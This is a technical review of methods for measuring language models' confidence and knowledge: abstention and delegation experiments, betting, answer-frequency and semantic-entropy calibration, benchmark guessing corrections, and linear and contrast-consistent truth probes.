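In the other experiment, the researchers told the model its answer was wrong, even when it was right, and recorded whether the model kept it. The table shows the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer, first for factual questions from SimpleQA and then averaged over four sets that also cover code, science and arithmetic. The researchers measured answer frequency only for the open models, using 100 samples.

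| Model | SimpleQA, P(True) | SimpleQA, answer frequency | Four sets, P(True) | Four sets, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | – | 0.84 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | – | 0.88 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | – | 0.44 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.89 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

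On SimpleQA, Llama seems to abandon the answers it is most sure of if we measure its confidence by P(True), but to defend them if we measure it by answer frequency. So a model may appear not to act on its confidence only because we measured that confidence badly. Each SimpleQA correlation is also noisy, because it is computed from ten groups, and with so few points chance can easily produce values up to about 0.65. The challenge also tests more than confidence, because a model may have learned to give way to users regardless of how sure it is.

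Pal and colleagues compare the three confidence measures by their average consistency with models' behavior. Answer frequency scores highest (0.61), followed by P(True) (0.47) and stated confidence (0.36). Answer frequency and stated confidence are about equally well calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.12 and 0.13, so the researchers conclude that calibration is a poor guide to consistency. But the averages come from different tests. The answer frequency average covers only the three open models' responses to a user's challenge, while the stated confidence average covers only betting and searching. For the same three models in the same challenge, P(True) averages 0.41, and Llama accounts for almost all of the gap between P(True) and answer frequency.

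Across models, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, ranging from −0.46 to 0.69 depending on the experiment and the measure. Consistency correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.51 on average. The correlations for betting and searching rest on seven models each, and with so few, a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The results do show that a well-calibrated model can act inconsistently, but it would take many more models to establish whether calibration and consistency are unrelated in general.

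### Answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gives better evidence that models act on their confidence in their factual answers. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, into multiple-choice questions. In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. The second round added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in that round.

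GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities and then calibrated, helped to predict when it would abstain in the second. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of a question's general difficulty, so the model was not merely avoiding questions that are hard for everyone.

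Abstaining improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, however. It skipped more than half of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, an improvement of only five points. If its answers stayed the same between rounds, it skipped about 53% of the questions it had gotten right and 63% of those it had gotten wrong.

The researchers then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence.

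This experiment shows that a direction in the activations controls abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, and their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. A direction that represented only a general willingness to answer might therefore have produced much the same result.

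In a further round, the models were told to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the wording that worked for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. The results therefore describe models and prompts for which the option to abstain had some effect.

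*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used penalties instead of stated thresholds and reports that abstention hardly changed as the penalty for an error rose from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above a credence of about 99%. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly failed to use it to decide well when to abstain. With a penalty, the model has to work out the threshold itself, which may be why penalties had less effect than stated thresholds, though the questions also differed. If a model's decision to answer doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, that decision doesn't show that its credence is above the threshold.

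### Handing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses a teammate instead of a penalty. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then decides whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already tested which questions each model could answer alone. He used factual questions from SimpleQA and science questions from GPQA, both in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

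A model that can detect its own uncertainty should keep the questions it would get right and pass on the others. Ackerman measured the correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly, controlling for topic, length and other surface features. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Newer models tended to do better, and results did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions.

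For models that reveal token probabilities, he also compared the decisions with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when evenly spread. The correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. A model's decisions could track its entropy closely and the model could still keep many questions it gets wrong, because its token probabilities separate right from wrong answers only moderately well (an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.75).

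Habits unrelated to the question also affect these decisions. Ackerman found that some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a preliminary write-up of the same game, found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too little. The pattern was similar when the model had no teammate and could pass instead. Of 11 models, eight improved their accuracy by delegating on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on the short factual questions. A tester can therefore learn more by comparing one model's decisions across questions than by comparing how often different models choose to answer.

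### Stakes on another model's answer

Abstaining and delegating are all-or-nothing choices, but *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) let models choose how much to bet on whether other models would answer correctly. Six models answered 100 math and logic questions. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max then predicted whether each model had answered each question correctly, using the question and a short description of the model. In the control runs, they only made predictions. In the betting runs, they started with a million LLMCoin, an invented currency, and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds.

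The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, but the difference was not statistically significant in this small pilot (p = 0.089). The size of the bet was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8 |

Todasco concludes that stakes give a clear signal of confidence, but part of the link between stake size and accuracy probably comes from the order of the bets. The models placed 150 bets in each of four rounds and could not stake more than they owned. This capped the average stake at 6,667 coins in the first round and about 29,000 in the last, when the average bankroll was 4.3 million. The models also learned between rounds which predictions had been right, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Later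 rounds would therefore have had both larger stakes and better predictions even if the models had staked the same amount on every question within a round. Comparing large and small stakes from the same round would remove this effect.

A bettor could also do well without judging individual questions. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, so large bets on those four would usually win. The pilot can't show that a stake is more informative than a stated probability, because the control runs collected only yes-or-no predictions.

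### How the form of the bet changes the result

An early attempt to get betting odds from models shows how easily those odds can fail to reflect a model's confidence. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 for fair odds on their own answers to 187 yes-or-no questions about causes. GPT-4o offered 1:1 odds 55% of the time, and 81% of the time when the prompt was shorter. These odds imply 50% confidence, but about 67% of its answers were right. When asked to reconsider answers on which it had offered 1:1 odds, GPT-4o kept 96% of them.

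The models seem to have understood "odds" differently. GPT-4-turbo never offered better than 1:1, while Mistral almost always did. Pawitan and Holmes suspected that GPT-4o had misunderstood the term, and they inverted all odds below 1 before comparing the models. This result is better evidence of a problem with the format than of what the models believe, and we can infer little from it about current models.

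Newer models understand gambles well enough to choose between them, but they still value them inconsistently. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but ask a higher price to sell the unlikely one. For example, someone might prefer an 80% chance of $5 to a 20% chance of $20, yet demand more money to give up the 20% chance. A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for such preference reversals. For each of 28 pairs of gambles, the models chose between the two in one conversation and priced each gamble in a separate one.

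At the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time, close to the 50% that coin flips would produce. At the highest settings, this fell to 30.7%. Random answers don't explain the whole pattern, because most of the disagreements went in the same direction as in people, and the models made few such errors when one gamble was clearly better than the other.

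The prompts stated all the probabilities, so the models had nothing to recall, and the inconsistency came from how they valued the gambles. A tester may therefore infer one credence from the price a model puts on a ticket and another from whether it accepts a bet, even if the model's belief is the same.

### When a stake adds information

Asking a model to bet on its answer is useful if the bet helps predict whether the answer is right, beyond what the model's stated confidence already predicts. The abstention experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* give some reason to expect this. Stated confidence and calibrated token probability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention beyond the other in all four models. A model's decision to answer can therefore reflect information in the token probabilities that its stated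 confidence leaves out. This is most useful for commercial models whose token probabilities users can't see.

If the tester can see token probabilities, the model's decision to answer or abstain may add little information. After accounting for both measures of confidence, the researchers found no other information about correctness in Gemma's activations that predicted abstention. A stake also adds nothing if the model responds the same way whatever the payoffs, and the result is hard to interpret if the stake itself changes the model's estimate.

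None of these experiments let a model choose how much to stake on its own answer to a factual question. Pal and colleagues used variable stakes for future events, and Todasco used them for other models' answers. In the tests on factual answers, the model could only answer or take an alternative, which was abstaining, delegating or searching. A direct test could ask a model for an answer and its confidence in one conversation, and ask it to choose a stake on the same answer in another. The odds would be fixed, and the model would get a fresh budget for every question. The tester could then apply Yamin and colleagues' sufficiency condition to the stakes.

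## What can be learned from counting a model's answers?

A single answer or bet depends partly on chance, so researchers often collect many and count them. Some ask the same question repeatedly and record how often the model gives each answer. Others ask many different questions, usually once each, and report the share the model gets right. Repeated answers to one question give evidence about whether the model knows a particular fact, though researchers dispute what they measure. A score over many questions describes the whole set, and it can be accurate without showing which facts the model knows.

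### Grouping answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris" or "It's Paris". A program that only compares strings counts these as different answers, which makes the model look less certain than it is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning instead. Their program samples ten answers to a question and puts two in the same group if a language model judges that they imply each other, given the question. An answer's frequency is then its group's share of the samples.

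The program summarizes how widely the answers spread with a number called semantic entropy:

SE = − Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and P(c) is the probability of group c. If the tester can see token probabilities, she adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If she can't, she uses the answer frequencies, which Farquhar and colleagues found to work about equally well. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

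Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking a model 100 times who directed the film *Fight Club*. If it names David Fincher 95 times and one other director five times, the semantic entropy is 0.20 nats. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the entropy is 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Entropy measures the spread across all the answers to a question, not how often the model gives a particular one. If the other five answers in the first case had named five different directors, the entropy would rise to 0.28, but Fincher's frequency would still be 95%.

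Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers in 30 combinations of tasks and models. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's last hidden state. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models.

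The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in others. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the program put these answers in separate groups and classified the model as uncertain. A tester who only wants to know whether the model knows the year should group them together. Any answer frequency therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the answers.

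### How many samples are enough?

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the frequency in n samples typically differs from p by about one standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model gives an answer 50% of the time, the estimate of that probability from counting has a standard error of about 18 percentage points with 8 samples and 5 points with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Small samples are a particular problem when a model's accuracy is near the pass mark. With eight samples and a majority threshold like WikiProfile's, a model that answers correctly 65% of the time would fail about 29% of the time.

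An answer that never appears may still have a small probability. If its probability is r, the chance of missing it in 1,000 samples is (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3%. Experiments on hidden knowledge that draw 1,000 samples per question can therefore rule out probabilities above about 0.3% with reasonable confidence, but not a probability of 0.1% or 0.2%.

The frequency of the most common answer is also biased upward. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. One of them will usually be ahead by chance, so the more common answer will make up 64% of eight samples on average, and 54% of 100 samples. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) remove this bias by choosing the most common answer in one half of the samples and measuring its frequency in the other half. They drew 50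 samples per question from five commercial models on three question sets. Splitting the samples lowered the calibration error for every model on every question set, but only by 0.006 to 0.020.

Taking more samples from one prompt doesn't make the result less dependent on that prompt. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that estimates based on meaning stayed stable when the researchers paraphrased a prompt, but changed substantially when they reordered the evidence in it. To learn whether a model knows a fact, a tester should therefore spread the samples over several versions of the prompt.

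### Does answer frequency measure credence?

Keeling and Street accept that language models may have credences, but doubt that current methods reliably measure them. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, since many of them want models that are honest about their internal states. Credences might explain some model abilities, such as describing a simulated space after moving through it by text commands. Statistical patterns in language might also explain these abilities, so Keeling and Street call the evidence inconclusive.

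If a model has credences, its weights presumably encode them, but answer frequencies also depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the token probabilities and rescales them, which turns a 60/40 split between two single-token answers into 69/31, since 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69.

Temperature can even change which answer is most common. Suppose a model asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species* begins its answer with "Charles" 30% of the time, "Darwin" 30% and "Alfred" 40%, and always follows "Charles" with "Darwin" and "Alfred" with "Russell Wallace". The answer is Darwin in 60% of samples at a temperature of 1 and in 53% at 0.5. Under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0), the answer is always Wallace, because "Alfred" is the most probable first token.

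Other sampling rules discard improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds p. If p is 0.9, a one-token answer with a probability of 95% is the only one left, and the model appears perfectly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50, but did not find their method very sensitive to such details. Discarding tokens matters less to someone who only wants to rank answers by reliability than to someone who wants to read a percentage such as 95% as a credence.

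Keeling and Street think that neutral settings would solve this problem. Training typically uses a temperature of 1, and top-p with p = 1 discards nothing, so the frequencies reflect the probabilities the model learned. But they point out that nothing yet guarantees these frequencies track the model's credences, if it has any. The learned probabilities are about which text comes next, whereas a credence is about whether a proposition is true.

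Answer frequencies can still be informative despite the argument from temperature, because testers can choose neutral settings. For one-token answers, a tester who knows the temperature can calculate the split at temperature 1. The missing guarantee is a more serious objection. One way to address it is to check whether answer frequencies match accuracy, as a well-informed agent's credences should.

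### Are answer frequencies calibrated?

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made an early comparison of stated confidence and answer frequency in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced the SimpleQA questions. They asked GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both to answer each question and state their confidence as a percentage. They also asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. Stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. Accuracy also rose with the frequency of the most common answer, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

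Their method could have biased this comparison in either direction. They grouped answers by matching strings, so different wordings of one answer could lower its frequency and make an overconfident model look calibrated. They also kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had answered it wrongly, which lowers the accuracy of similar models and makes them look overconfident. Some reference answers were also wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3%, and Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later reported incorrect labels, redundant questions and unbalanced topics. The finding that frequent answers are more often right is therefore more secure than the close match between frequency and accuracy for o1-preview.

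Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why frequencies should match accuracy at all. It applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. Suppose that on a group of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its preferred answer 70% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −ln(probability of the correct text), which here is

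−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability of its preferred answer to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training would probably find such a simple improvement. But the network can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, sampling 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than one that also went through Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones.

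Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on math problems, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned through grade-school problems became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples.

This suggests being more cautious with answer frequencies from chat models, and recent results support that. The table shows the calibration errors Wang and colleagues measured on SimpleQA, using frequencies from the split-sample method. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

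| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error of stated confidence | Error of answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 22.9 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Across all three sets of questions, answer frequency had a lower error than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since Wang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 100% whenever they couldn't read the stated one. Frequency was still far from accuracy in most cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer to a SimpleQA question in 83.5% of samples on average, but that answer was right only 48.2% of the time.

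Developers can also train for calibrated frequencies. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering correctly and for giving more consistent answers when it is right. This makes frequencies more useful as warnings of error, but good calibration may then be a product of the reward. Keeling and Street distinguish between getting calibrated probabilities out of a model and measuring its confidence, and calibration alone shows only that the probabilities are calibrated.

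Nakkiran and colleagues' theory supplies part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street find missing. It gives a reason why the frequency of a base model's answer should carry information about that answer's accuracy, and it requires the network to have some estimate of its own answers. It doesn't show that this estimate works like a belief, for instance by guiding what the model bets on. The training loss also compares the model's output with text, and that text may be false.

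### Repeating a falsehood

If most of the training text on a subject repeats a misconception, a model that predicts the text well will repeat it too. Its answer frequency may then be close to 100% and its semantic entropy close to 0, as they would be for a fact it knows. A high frequency could still be a fair measure of the model's credence, since people can also be confident of a falsehood. But it can't show that the model knows the answer without a separate check that the answer is true.

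Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D, a different variant of the protein. They state that the method doesn't help with systematic errors. They measured its AUROC of 0.790 against wrong answers of every kind, so that figure probably understates how well it detects arbitrary errors.

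Consistent errors may make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that inconsistent errors become much rarer in larger models, while consistent ones stay about as common or become more common. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on consistent errors. But different models often make different consistent errors, and detection improved when the researchers added information from a second model's hidden states. Asking several models is therefore a better check than drawing more samples from one, though models that learned from the same false text may give the same wrong answer.

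### Varied answers without doubt

A model's answers can also vary when it isn't missing any facts. Suppose a prompt says that someone rolls a fair die, then ends with the unfinished sentence "The die lands on face". A model that represents the situation perfectly should give each number one sixth of the time. The entropy would be 1.79 nats, higher than in the *Fight Club* example with three directors, even though the model would have no doubt about any fact in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not distinguish uncertainty caused by limited information from uncertainty caused by chance in the data.

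Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, used prompts like this to compare a model's stated answer with what they call its revealed belief, the probability distribution over possible completions. They computed this distribution directly from the next-token probabilities. To get the stated answer, they asked a multiple-choice question about the probability of an outcome. They used more than 500 variants with dice, coins and random choices, and tested open models that were among the strongest of their size in May 2024.

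For a single die, the stated answers were almost always right, but the completions were far from uniform. Most models favored the first possible outcome, such as face 1 or option A. Llama 3 70B strongly preferred "Left" to "Right" when the prompt called them equally likely, and reversing their order did not fully reverse the preference. When the prompt mentioned an earlier roll, the models gave that number a higher or lower probability, even if the prompt stated that the rolls were independent. Instruction training did not improve the completions.

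The stated answers were sometimes worse. When a prompt revealed that a roll was even, the completions gave odd numbers almost no probability, but the stated answers were often wrong.

Mondal and colleagues conclude that revealed beliefs differ significantly from stated answers. But a model can give skewed completions without believing that the die is loaded. The text it learned from may mention some outcomes more often, and a person writing a story about a die may also keep picking the same few numbers. The experiment is better evidence that completion probabilities can reflect patterns in text than that the models hold two conflicting beliefs about dice.

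Factual questions can produce the same ambiguity. Wei and colleagues found a SimpleQA question about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015. A model that knew both dates might give each half the time, and the entropy of its answers, 0.69 nats, would look like doubt. For another question, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, so a model could vary its answer because it had learned both. A tester can look for such cases by asking for all correct answers or whether sources disagree.

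### One score over many questions

A benchmark score avoids some of these problems because a few ambiguous questions have little effect on a large total. It has a different problem, which is that some right answers are guesses. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers in a multiple-choice test with m options and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m, so k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

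A score of 70% with four options therefore implies that the model knows (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60% of the answers. This correction assumes that the model always answers correctly when it knows the fact and is equally likely to choose each option when it doesn't. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| What happens on questions the model doesn't know | Share known at a score of 70% |
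|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 60% |
| Rules out one wrong option, then guesses | 55% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 40% |
| Picks a false answer it has learned on 10% of all questions, guesses on the rest | 63% |

You can't tell from the score alone which row is correct. The assumption of random guessing also fails if a model tends to pick the first option, as in Mondal and colleagues' experiment. If the right answer were often option A, the model would get more than a quarter of the marks on questions it doesn't know.

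Free-form answers make lucky guesses rarer, but the total then depends on how often a model attempts an answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 38.2% of all questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9%, but GPT-4o left only 1% unanswered and Claude left 35%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-4o got 38% right and Claude got 44.5%. Claude may have known some of the answers it didn't give, so its lower total doesn't establish that it knew fewer. Wei and colleagues therefore report right, wrong and unattempted answers separately.

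### From a total to a single fact

Suppose the 70% score came from 100 questions and the assumptions behind the correction hold. Then the model knows about 60 of the answers and guessed about ten correctly, but the total doesn't show which 60 it knows. Even with the individual answers, a tester can only give each right answer about an 86% chance (60 out of 70) of being one the model knows. Two models that each know 60 of the 100 facts might have as few as 20 of them in common.

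A high score on a history test is some reason to expect a model to know when Queen Elizabeth died, but the model may still get that date wrong. A low score doesn't show that the model lacks a particular fact, especially on a test like SimpleQA, whose authors chose questions that models had failed.

A tester can narrow down which facts a model knows by combining both kinds of counting. She asks each multiple-choice question four times, shuffling the options each time. Random guessing gets all four right with a probability of 1 in 256, so if the model guesses randomly on 40 questions, she should expect it to pass fewer than one. Without shuffling, a model that always chose option A could pass every question whose answer was A. Shuffling doesn't rule out guesses based on the options' content, however. A model that always picks the most famous naturalist will choose Darwin all four times, even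 if it hasn't learned who wrote the book.

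## What can be read from a model's internal states?

Questions, bets and counts all depend on a model's output. A probe reads the model's activations, which may contain information about a fact that the output doesn't reveal. A probe's accuracy is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell which property the probe detects and whether the model uses that property.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for truth, a researcher first collects statements and labels each one 1 if true and 0 if false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a set of 6,084 labeled statements in 2023, including "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (1) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (0). The researcher then runs each statement through the model and saves the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the saved state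 is 4,096 numbers per statement, and these are the probe's only input.

She then fits the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe, which computes

p = σ( w · (h − μ) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state in the training set, and w contains one weight for each number in h. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding the results. Training adjusts w to bring p, the probe's probability that the statement is true, as close as possible to the labels. If hidden states had only two numbers, weights of (2, −1) and a centered state, h − μ, of (1, 0.5) would give a sum of 1.5 and a p of 0.82. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving a hidden state along it raises p.

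Finally, she tests the probe on statements it hasn't seen. If the same cities appear in the training and test sets, the probe may succeed by remembering them, so a stricter test holds out a whole subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) did this with LLaMA 30B and seven subjects in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Chance was about 50%, and accuracy at the last layer ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 97% for capitals. These figures are somewhat too high, because the capitals overlapped with another set about cities and each figure comes from the best of ten probes. The probes were small neural networks with several layers, which can fit more complicated patterns than a linear probe can.

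Researchers can train probes on answers as well as statements, as Gekhman and colleagues did to rank candidate answers to a question.

### What the labels teach the probe

A probe learns to predict the labels, and many properties other than truth would predict them equally well. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and written in the style of an encyclopedia. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe could detect any of these properties and still score well. Some labels are doubtful. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset labels as true the claim that humans have five senses, which many textbooks repeat but which is not clearly correct. On such items, a probe that detected what textbooks claim would outscore one that detected truth.

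The labels also record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If a model has learned a common misconception, a probe that detected the model's beliefs perfectly would be marked wrong on that statement. Researchers can reduce this problem by implanting facts during training, so that they know what the model was taught.

A probe can even be accurate by reversing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare it to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good, but they don't express what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe that outputs 0.8 has not necessarily measured a credence of 0.8 in the model, because training penalizes the probe for errors in that number but doesn't penalize the model.

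To test whether probes can read credences, Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing a random draw from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and labeling the statement "The ball drawn is purple" 0.4. But the model could calculate this chance from the prompt, so a probe's success wouldn't establish that it can read the model's credence in a remembered fact.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the tags had nothing to do with grammar, a probe could only succeed by memorizing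 them. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorize almost any labeling, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes.

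In a control task for truth probes, the random labels have to follow something that recurs across statements, such as the country a statement mentions. If every statement got its own random label, every probe would score about 50% on new statements, however good it was at memorizing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover a right answer. Earlier states tend to help more, so a probe could succeed by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeded this control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

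A probe may have low selectivity even when it reads its answers from the model's activations rather than learning the task itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, even though another test had suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode such labels.

Even high selectivity doesn't show that a linear probe detects truth, because a probe that detected whether people commonly believe a statement could be just as selective. Control tasks address memorization, but they don't distinguish truth from properties that accompany it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong when that property is truth.

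### Searching without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method designed to avoid the problem of labels. It assumes that a model that represents truth should represent a statement and its negation as having opposite truth values.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the hidden state of each and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from the "Yes" states, and likewise for "No". Otherwise a probe could satisfy the assumption by noticing which word came last. It then trains a probe to minimize the average over all pairs of

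L = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

where p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5, which would satisfy the first term perfectly but give a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer a question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and says "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

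The loss pushes all the probe's answers toward certainty, however confident the model is. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of almost zero. The probe can therefore show at most which of two answers the model favors. It also doesn't show which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so no probe could score below 50%.

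They tested six models on ten datasets but left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. The table compares the accuracy of the probe, a second probe trained on labels, and the model's own answers, which were adjusted so that the model chose each option equally often.

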